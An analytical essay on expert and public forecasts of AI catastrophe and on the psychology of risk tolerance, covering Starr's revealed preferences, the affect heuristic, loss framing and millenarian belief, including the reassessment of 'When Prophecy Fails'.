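The panel's forecasts come closer than the AI Impacts survey to measuring how large a change experts expect. On average, the experts gave a 63% chance, and the public a 43% chance, that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts gave a 32% chance that it would rank with the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes wide gaps between experts and the public on what AI will do to jobs, the economy and healthcare. But an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's could be good or bad, so the forecasts do not show how much benefit the experts hope for.

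The panel's 76 industry members made much the same forecasts as its academic computer scientists, economists and policy experts. About a quarter of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But the heads of the AI companies have predicted much faster progress than the typical panel member.

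Specialists in catastrophic risk are far more worried. In February 2026, ahead of a summit on the subject, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had chosen the guests partly because they already took such risks seriously, so a high estimate is unsurprising. One critic complained that the guest list represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field.

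Estimates also depend on which event people are asked about. The table compares the summit survey with the 2023 survey and a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. Grace and colleagues cite the tournament's results.

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, at any time | 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
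| AI authors, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting political and other events. Their figure is about a thirteenth of the AI authors' 5%, but it covers extinction alone, while the 5% also includes disempowerment, a broader idea that not everyone considers a catastrophe. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might still be good. For someone with that view, much of the p(doom) figure would not count as disaster in the break-even formula.

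AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024. In its *FAQ*, posted after the 2023 results had appeared in a journal, the group said the new results were "coming soon".

### How far to trust the numbers

The wording of the questions clearly affects the answers. The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. The answers about timing were even less consistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a separate group, asked about every occupation, gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wrote that this contrast "makes no sense" and suggested mostly disregarding the later date.

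Grace and colleagues say that they cannot explain the gap and that such effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. To address this, they ask the same thing in several ways and report all the results. Adamczewski would instead combine the two questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also stresses how little the experts agree. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

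Some critics doubt that respondents who answer "5%" really mean 5%. In a study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replied that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and they can hardly all have meant a tiny chance. Those who had thought longest about the subject, and so had the most practice with such probabilities, gave similar or slightly higher figures.

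That is a good answer to the objection that the true figure is tiny, but it is weaker evidence that respondents would distinguish 5% from 2% or 8%. Some of them may use "5%" as a conventional way to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", which would also help explain why the median has not moved since 2016. A figure like that is too rough to compare with a risk tolerance such as Aaronson's 2%.

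The other main objection is that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest reason is that people who had thought about these effects little or very little gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%.

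This last check supports the median better than the other figures. If worried researchers were moderately overrepresented among respondents, the median could stay at 5% while the mean, or the share who gave at least 10%, rose. AI Impacts admits that some bias of this kind is hard to eliminate. In 2024, it asked people who declined the survey why, and two of the twelve who replied wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

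Critics have also suggested that the survey might be slanted to please its funders, which include Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI safety. AI Impacts replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

The shortage of industry researchers in the sample matters more for the question of who accepts catastrophic risk. When Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied, the largest difference was in employment. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The industry researchers who did answer gave extremely good outcomes a median probability of about 13%, compared with 10% for academics, and both groups gave extremely bad outcomes 5%. Industry researchers therefore seem slightly more hopeful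 than academics and no less afraid, but "industry" covers every company that publishes AI research, and only some of these researchers work at the few laboratories building the most powerful systems.

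## Do people who see more benefit tolerate more risk, or see less of it?

The surveys of AI researchers recorded how likely respondents think disaster is, but not how large a chance of it they would accept. Researchers have been trying to measure acceptance of risk from older technologies for more than fifty years. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr estimated it from accident statistics. He assumed that society had arrived at an acceptable balance of benefit and harm by trial and error. If so, the death rates people have long lived with show how much risk they will accept. This method is known as revealed preferences.

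Starr compared the risk of death from various activities with an estimate of their benefit in dollars, and concluded that acceptable risk is "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits". By that rule, people would accept about eight times the risk from a technology with twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

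If Starr was right that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, people's tolerance rises far faster than expected value can justify. If the status quo is worth 1, disaster 0 and success 1 + b, the break-even risk is b/(1 + b), so doubling a small benefit only about doubles the acceptable risk.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data and did not get a cube from any of them.

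| Data | Accepted risk rises with benefit to the power of | Effect of doubling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's claim | 3 | 8 times the risk |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | about 6 | 64 times |
| Miners' extra pay for danger | about 1 | 2 times |

Starr compared miners' accident rates with their whole wage. Otway and Cohen first subtracted $2 an hour, roughly what a miner would earn for the same work without the danger, and found that risk then rose in a straight line with pay rather than with its cube. The curve for involuntary risks depends on three data points: cars, airlines and electricity. Starr had a fourth, natural hazards, but they have no benefit, so he placed them arbitrarily. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. Under a cube law, that tenfold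 difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

Even with better data, it would be hard to infer people's tolerance for risk from their choices. Accident records show the actual risk, but people act on the risk they perceive. Someone who buys a dangerous car believing it is safe has not shown tolerance for danger, and a miner may stay in a dangerous job because no other is available. It is equally hard to infer a researcher's tolerance for risk from their decision to continue building AI.

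### Asking people directly

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues put the question to 76 people connected with the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, and *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), their paper on the results, describes the method in detail.

Participants considered thirty activities and technologies, including vaccinations, nuclear power and handguns. One group rated the benefits to society and ignored the risks, and another rated the risk of death and ignored the benefits. The lowest item on each list scored 10, and an item twice as beneficial or risky scored 20. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this factor to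 get the acceptable risk. In 2013, for example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and the group that rated risk thought on average that vehicles should be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 6.3.

In the 1978 study, people accepted somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities. The correlation was 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. With thirty items, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so only the first was significant. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship in 2013. Their correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, and neither differed significantly from zero.

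Part of the reason may be that the later participants were more content with things as they were. They called the present level of risk acceptable in two-thirds of their judgments, compared with 40% in 1978. When participants call the present level acceptable, the calculated acceptable risk equals the perceived risk, which had no significant relationship to benefit in either study. As a result, the acceptable risk from handguns came out more than five times as high as that from vaccinations, even though handguns scored 26 for benefit and vaccinations 70. The participants can hardly have meant that handguns were worth more deaths. They may have thought that people choose to own guns, or that nothing could be done about them.

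The instructions also defined a risk as acceptable if making the activity safer would not be worth the trade-offs, which is different from risk tolerance. Someone may insist on very safe vaccines because they are easy to make safe, and still want vaccination to go ahead if it were ten times as dangerous. And since the correlations compare activities, they could show at most that people allow more danger from useful things, not whether a person with high hopes for nuclear power would accept more risk from it than a person with low hopes.

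Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk still depended heavily on dread, which people feel most about dangers that are catastrophic, involuntary and hard to control. An AI catastrophe would be all three. People who build AI systems may feel more in control of them than others do, and so dread them less at the same odds of catastrophe.

### Liking a technology can make it seem safer

In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that people who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, while people who disliked it did the reverse. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people often rely on their general feeling about a technology instead of judging its risks and benefits separately. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic. Psychologists use "affect" to mean a feeling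 that something is good or bad.

The pattern is surprising because risk and benefit should, if anything, be positively correlated in the real world. Useful technologies may be safe or dangerous, but society tends to ban those that are dangerous and useless. A less interesting possible explanation was that people asked about risk subtracted the benefits and reported what was left, which would link the two answers even if feelings played no part.

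Finucane and colleagues tested their idea in two experiments. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, about half of them with only 5.2 seconds for each rating. If people rely on feelings when they judge quickly, time pressure should strengthen the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit. It did for 19 of the 23 items. Under time pressure, students who thought alcohol more beneficial also thought it much less risky (a correlation of −0.71), but there was no such relationship among students with unlimited time (0.07). The groups were small, though, and when the researchers calculated a correlation across the items for each student, the averages were barely distinguishable statistically (−0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without).

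The second experiment is more relevant to AI because it changed what people believed. More than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short passage on each. Each student read only one kind of message, such as high benefit or low risk. A passage on nuclear power's good safety record reduced its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not mention benefits. But when a passage changed the rating it was about, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in only 45% of cases. It stayed the same in 31% and moved against the prediction in 23%.

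Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain after publishing their analysis plan. The table shows how ratings changed, on the ten-point scale, for whichever of risk or benefit a passage did not discuss.

| What the passage said | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
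| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

Three of the four results match the prediction. The exception is that learning of a low benefit did not make a technology seem more dangerous, perhaps because people know that useless technologies are seldom allowed to be very risky. The result in the first row matters most here, because it shows that people who read only about a technology's benefits came to think it safer. Feelings may not be the cause. Efendic and colleagues found that risk and benefit ratings were more strongly linked among Americans in a pleasant mood, which fits the affect heuristic, but they stress that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feelings produce the effect. Some participants may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". There is also no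 way to convert a fall of 0.62 on such a scale into percentage points of p(doom).

### Why optimists can look tolerant of risk

Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a simple formula that separates the two possibilities. A person's willingness to take a risk is B − bR, where B is the perceived benefit, R is the perceived risk and b is how much the person dislikes risk. The person goes ahead if the result is positive, so the highest risk they would accept is B/b.

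Suppose a researcher with b = 2 rates the benefit of a project at 6 and its risk at 4. The most risk they would accept is 3, so they refuse. They then read about the diseases AI could cure and raise their rating of the benefit to 8. They would now accept a risk of 4, which equals their rating of the risk, so they could decide either way. If the reading also lowers their rating of the risk to 3, they go ahead with some confidence.

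The researcher moved from refusal to enthusiasm for two reasons. Their tolerance for danger rose from 3 to 4, as it should when there is more to gain, and their estimate of the danger fell from 4 to 3, for no good reason. Their dislike of risk, b, did not change. An observer who saw only the move to enthusiasm might attribute all of it to greater tolerance. Better evidence about the danger could correct the estimate, but it would not settle a disagreement about how much danger the benefits justify.

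### What the public makes of AI's risks and benefits

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years (Dolan, 2025, *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*). They rated how likely each development was, how risky it seemed to them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it was overall. On average, participants rated the risks higher than the benefits and viewed the developments negatively overall. They liked the idea of AI that improves health or talks with the elderly, and strongly disliked AI in warfare or in life-and-death decisions.

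Perceived benefit predicted the overall verdict better than perceived risk did. Together, they accounted for more than 96% of the variation in verdicts between the statements. Philipp Brauner, who led the study, told Dolan that developers and policymakers who want people to accept AI might therefore achieve more by highlighting benefits than by reducing risks. He called this finding controversial given the real dangers. If the experiments on nuclear power and gas carry over to AI, highlighting its benefits would also make it seem safer, even though the actual risks would be unchanged.

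None of this measures tolerance for risk. A person can view a development positively because it seems worth a large risk or because it seems to carry little, and the same person gave all the ratings within moments. Ratings on such a scale are also far from estimates of the probability of disaster. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a related comparison of Germany and China, asked people to rate the personal risk of a development assuming it had already happened.

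Participants who were more familiar with AI rated its benefits higher and its threats lower. The affect heuristic predicts this pattern, though people who know AI well might also have better reasons for their opinions. Participants did not consider the developments they thought beneficial any more likely to happen, which counts against simple wishful thinking. If hope distorts their judgment, it seems to do so by making AI look safer.

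The choice of topics can also create a misleading correlation, as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) acknowledges. If researchers mostly pick developments that stand out for great benefit or great risk, the two will be negatively correlated on their list even if they are unrelated in general. Experiments that change one belief and measure the other avoid this problem. The same paper reports that academic AI experts differed from the German public on every scale, though mostly by small amounts.

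In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 dangers, including civilisational collapse. Voters thought the dangers were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and a larger share of them wanted to slow or pause AI development. Different beliefs about the danger could therefore explain the whole disagreement over speed, even if both groups tolerate risk equally. The researchers could not tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. The 120 experts were also drawn from 8,000 who were emailed, so they may not be typical.

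### How a study could separate tolerance from optimism

No study with a sound sample appears to have asked people what chance of extinction they would accept for a stated benefit. An informal online poll offers a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction, but anyone can vote in it, and because it uses only one pair of odds, it cannot measure the highest risk a voter would take. Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk in return for a thousand-year life remains untested.

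A proper test would need two parts. In the first, researchers would describe an AI project to several groups, promising each a different benefit, such as a cure for most cancers, an end to ageing, or a lasting utopia. They would then ask whether the project should go ahead if the chance of extinction were 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and so on. The highest chance a person accepts is their risk tolerance. If it is higher in the groups promised larger benefits, people are accepting more risk in exchange for more benefit.

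In the second part, new participants would read the same descriptions without any odds and estimate the danger themselves. If their estimates are lower where the promised benefit is larger, people are seeing the project as safer because of the benefit. Both effects could occur, and the design would show which is greater. Each group would need about 290 people to give a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. That is feasible even with AI researchers, since 2,778 of them answered the 2023 survey.

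The odds in the first part are useful only if people believe them. Someone convinced that AI is safe may read "10%" and answer as though it were 1%, which would look like high risk tolerance. The researchers could check by asking participants afterwards how dangerous they thought the project was, or could describe an invented technology that nobody has feelings about yet. They would also have to say what happens if the project does not go ahead. Otherwise, participants who expect a rival to build the same system, or expect a war if the project doesn't happen, would be comparing the project with different alternatives from everyone else.

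Whether people tolerate more risk or see less of it matters when setting limits on risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that AI companies decide in advance how much risk is too much, as regulators of aviation and nuclear power do. One of their reasons is to prevent motivated reasoning, in which people who want to go ahead persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable. A fixed limit stops tolerance from rising as the payoff gets closer, but it doesn't stop estimates of the risk from falling. Koessler and colleagues warn that it may even reward artificially low estimates. The affect heuristic suggests that estimates could be too low even if nobody lowered them deliberately.

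### The promise of utopia makes extinction seem worse

Hope can also make people more protective of the future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who devised the original comparison, asked which step down is bigger. People who think mainly of the victims will say the first, because it kills 80% of humanity and the second adds only the remaining 20%. The second step is bigger for those who think of all the generations that would never live, and they therefore regard extinction as uniquely bad.

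Schubert and colleagues gave each group a different version of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
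| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

In the utopian version, humanity lives on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. In both countries, this version more than tripled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37% to 77%. The reminder about the long-term future had a smaller effect. Schubert and colleagues infer that people care about how good the future would be as well as how long it would last. That is plausible, but participants given the reminder read that humanity could have a long future, whereas those given the utopian version read that it would, so some of the gap may come from the added certainty.

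These results bear on the dispute between Bostrom and Habryka over whether ordinary people are indifferent to extinction. Without prompting, most people judge by the number of deaths, much as the person-affecting view would suggest, but they are not indifferent to extinction. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, participants felt strongly that humanity should prevent its own extinction, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). When Schubert and colleagues described what humanity would lose through extinction, a majority gave the answer Parfit favoured.

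Whether people who expect a utopia from AI will be especially cautious depends on how they think humanity can get there. In the experiment, humanity only had to survive to reach the utopia, so describing it made the status quo more valuable. For an AI developer who believes that only AI can bring utopia, the prospect makes success more valuable instead. If a utopia is worth 10, the present 1 and a disaster 0, and humanity can reach the utopia only by gambling on AI, the break-even risk of disaster is 90%. If humanity would get there anyway, but later, and the delay reduces the value from 10 to 9, the break-even risk is 10%.

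Schubert and colleagues did not offer anyone a gamble, so their results cannot show how much risk people would take. Someone could consider extinction uniquely bad and still accept a 5% chance of it for a large enough reward.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

People also take more risk when every option looks like a loss. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. In both cases, most participants chose the option with the lower expected value, either to guarantee a gain or to have a chance of avoiding a loss.

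Whether people see an outcome as a loss depends on what they compare it with. Those who take their present life for granted will see AI as a threat to something they already have. But if they dwell on aging and death, as Bostrom invites them to with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", they see a certain loss that only AI might prevent. The odds and outcomes are the same in both descriptions, but the second is more likely to make people gamble. In the break-even formula, by contrast, a worse status quo means that people actually have less to lose. Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose between imaginary sums of money, however, and the pattern may not hold for a gamble in which losing means human extinction.

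## What does the psychology of millenarian expectation show?

Religious movements have long promised a perfect world after a time of disaster, so they offer some evidence on how people behave when they expect both. Scholars call such hopes millenarian, after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the historian Norman Cohn listed five features of the salvation these movements expect. It is collective (the faithful will enjoy it together), terrestrial (it will come on earth, not in heaven), imminent (it will come soon), total (it will make life perfect, not just better), and miraculous (supernatural powers will bring it about or help to).

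Millenarian movements differ in whether they wait for the new world or try to bring it about. The followers of William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, mostly prayed and prepared for Christ's return on 22 October 1844. The Anabaptists who took over the German city of Münster in 1534 believed they were founding the New Jerusalem, and they held the city against a besieging army for more than a year. AI developers are closer to the Anabaptists because they are trying to build the new world themselves, so evidence about believers who wait may not apply to them.

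Millenarian belief also changes the gamble. The break-even formula treats disaster and success as alternatives, whereas a believer may see disaster as the way to success. Suppose that disaster leads to paradise with probability q and otherwise leaves nothing of value. Disaster is then worth qS instead of 0, and the break-even risk becomes

(S − Q)/(S − qS).

Suppose paradise is worth 10 and the status quo 1. If disaster has no chance of ending in paradise (q = 0), the break-even risk is 90%. If that chance is only 10%, the break-even risk reaches 100%, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher should prefer even certain disaster to life as it is. A researcher who thinks that extinction would be final has a q of 0 and therefore lacks this reason for recklessness, however good success would be.

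### What Americans believe about the end of the world

The most direct evidence on such beliefs and risk comes from *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), by the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then surveyed 1,409 American adults, having preregistered the analysis. They recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

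*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses* (Petrova, 2026) describes a questionnaire that measured five beliefs about the end of the world: how soon participants thought it would come, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force would, how much influence they personally had over it, and whether it would ultimately be good or bad. Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). The technological risks included unregulated AI.

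Participants rated the risk's severity, their tolerance for its harmful effects, and their support for extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three actions they were asked about: devoting 10% of American GDP to the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

Overall, 28.9% of participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The psychologists recruited participants by religion, so the national share could differ. Pew Research Center found that about 40% of American adults think the end times have begun, but people can think this without expecting the world to end in their lifetime. The table shows how each belief was related to people's responses.

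| Belief about the end of the world | Responses that went with it |
|---|---|
| It is near | Seeing global risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing global risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| A divine or supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some influence over it | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |
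| It will ultimately be good | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. The second figure is equivalent to a correlation of 0.4, which is substantial for a survey of attitudes. Even so, knowing what someone believes about the end would reduce the typical error in guessing their tolerance by only about 8%. These percentages don't show how much of the link comes from seeing the end as good.

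Under the modified formula, people who see the end as good should tolerate more risk. Billet said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by "the end of the world" some people mean extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some a transformation that may lead to a utopia. For people with a utopia in mind, q is high. Billet added that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and believe they have a personal role to play, can tolerate threats that distress others. An AI developer who hopes to steer humanity through a dangerous transition would hold both beliefs.

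The psychologists found it harder to explain why people who welcomed the end also supported extreme action against global risks, since one might expect them to do nothing. They tested whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking explained the result, and neither did. The actions they offered may be part of the explanation. Martial law and revolution are gambles too, and someone who expects a better order to follow collapse has less reason to fear them. A general tendency to agree with survey statements could also raise all these scores together.

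In this study, "risk tolerance" means how far participants said they could put up with the effects of a pandemic or a nuclear war, with no benefit offered in return. It doesn't measure the highest odds of catastrophe they would accept. A person who is resigned to a danger may still refuse to create one for the sake of a benefit.

The study is also correlational. The psychologists assigned the risks at random, but not the beliefs, so they cannot tell whether a hopeful view of the end makes people tolerant of risk. People who cope well with danger may instead be more hopeful about how the world will end. The results held after the researchers allowed for neuroticism and political conservatism, though another trait could still explain them. StudyFinds wrote that apocalyptic belief reaches into "Silicon Valley boardrooms", but the researchers chose participants by religion and did not set out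 to study people who build AI. The nonreligious participants, who may resemble AI researchers more than the others do, rarely saw the end as good.

### Does expecting the end make people neglect the future?

The weaker support for prevention among people who expect a divine cause fits an older suspicion about religion and climate change. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, argued that believers in Christian end-times theology oppose costly climate policies because they expect humanity to have less time left. Expecting less time does make future benefits worth less. Someone who thinks the world has a 1% chance of ending each year should value a benefit due in fifty years at about 61% of its full worth, or 8% if the yearly chance is 5%.

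The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than its logic. The political scientists Barker and Bearce asked people whether Jesus would return to Earth "someday", and 56% said yes. They reported that this group was less likely, by more than 12%, to agree strongly that global warming required immediate government action. But "someday" could mean ten thousand years from now. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* objected that the Second Coming has been part of the Nicene Creed since at least 381, so the question identifies orthodox Christians in general.

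*Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a Religion Dispatches article by a field researcher who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians, points out other problems. The survey question combined four claims: that warming is a problem, that government should deal with it, that it should do so at once, and that the aim is to prevent catastrophe. Many of the Christians interviewed distrusted all government. In all nine focus groups, people thought scientists were predicting the end of the world, and rejected this because they believed only the Bible could foretell it. Either attitude would lead someone to disagree with the question without being indifferent to the future.

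The researcher did find some apathy, mainly in a small-town Pentecostal church where people felt the last days had arrived. One member was sorry for the polar bears but saw their fate as "just a part of the world coming to an end". Most of the others pointed out that they still kept bank accounts and sent their children to college. The researcher concluded that end-times belief probably contributes only modestly to climate inaction. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, and mentions a study of young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction.

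The 2026 survey results count against the idea that people neglect the future simply because they expect little of it. Respondents who thought the end was near supported extreme action to prevent disaster more than others did, and Billet remarked in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that such believers "care deeply" about the future. Support for action probably depends on whether people think anyone can stop the disaster, which gives them a reason to act if humans are causing it but not if God has decided on it. Jones's conclusions about safety spending differed from Growiec and Prettner's for much the same reason.

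Belief in something that outlasts humanity can also make the prospect of extinction less threatening. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five studies of people's reactions to predictions of humanity's end. In two of them, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end than people without that belief. In the other three, such believers became more resistant when they had "symbolic immortality" in mind, which means living on through one's children, work or nation, all of which depend on humanity's survival.

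Some AI researchers might see intelligent machines as heirs who would carry on what humanity valued. If so, human extinction would not end these researchers' symbolic immortality, and they might mind it less. Nobody seems to have tested this. The three later studies also suggest how hope could lower a risk estimate. Participants who were thinking of a legacy were more inclined to reject scientific evidence that humanity was in danger. This differs from the affect heuristic, in which liking a technology makes it seem safer.

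### What believers do when the date passes

People who have given up a great deal for a promised future may also find it hard to accept evidence against it. The best-known study of this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers went undercover to join a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

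No saucers came. Early the next morning, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to Festinger and his co-authors, followers who had shunned publicity now sought it eagerly, because winning converts would reassure them that they had been right. They used the case to support the theory of cognitive dissonance. According to this theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and change some of those beliefs to relieve it. The following year, Festinger wrote that the conviction of those who had faced the failure together "did not seem to waver" (quoted in Bunk's *It's One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*).

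The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in 2025, and they contradict much of this. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) shows that the group was recruiting energetically before the prophecy failed. *When Prophecy Fails* says that none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received the group's first announcement published it, but a magazine printed it that September. The psychologists' own notes describe one of Martin's followers, shortly before the flood was due, "pounding, and forcing" some visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the saved.

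The researchers also helped produce the behaviour they reported. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry" and thought he had a spiritual mission. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, followed him, and Riecken asked for help with doubts he was pretending to have. Laughead told him about everything he had sacrificed and said, "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and declared his faith restored, and Martin then wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Laughead's speech shows someone reasoning from what he has already given up, but he gave it to comfort a man who was only acting.

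The aftermath is more disputed. Kelly holds that the group dissolved at once and that Martin recanted, since she told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue. None of the 24 later volumes of her teachings defends the prophecy. But Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was "our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like reinterpreting the prophecy than rejecting it. The historian Aaron Gulyas said in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general afterwards. Kelly answers that the psychologists had made a narrower claim, that belief in the failed prophecy itself would survive.

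Kelly's case against the claim about recruitment is convincing, and other research supports it. Psychologists who studied a Pentecostal group after its prediction of an apocalypse failed in the early 1960s found that members kept their faith but did not rush to win converts. Among Jehovah's Witnesses, failed predictions reduced recruitment. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), a review of other cases, Kelly argues that scholars overestimated how often groups survive because those that collapse leave fewer traces to study. The most common outcome in the review was the group's demise. Groups that based their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's personal revelations.

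Gulyas thinks the flaws in the study damage the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. That seems right, because much of the later work on the theory consists of laboratory experiments. Still, the case of Martin's followers doesn't prove that people who hope for a transformed world become immune to evidence.

### Is superintelligence a millenarian hope?

Several scholars have argued that expectations of superintelligence belong to this tradition. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for invention to a medieval Christian hope that the useful arts could help restore the perfection Adam had lost. He saw AI, spaceflight and genetic engineering as continuations of that hope, and complained that people who seek to transcend the human condition pay too little attention to ordinary human needs.

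In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, he found dissatisfaction with the present world, hope for a perfect one, and the promise of new bodies fit to live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into machines, whereas the older writers expected God to raise the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil also rely on evolution and technological progress, rather than God, to guarantee the outcome.

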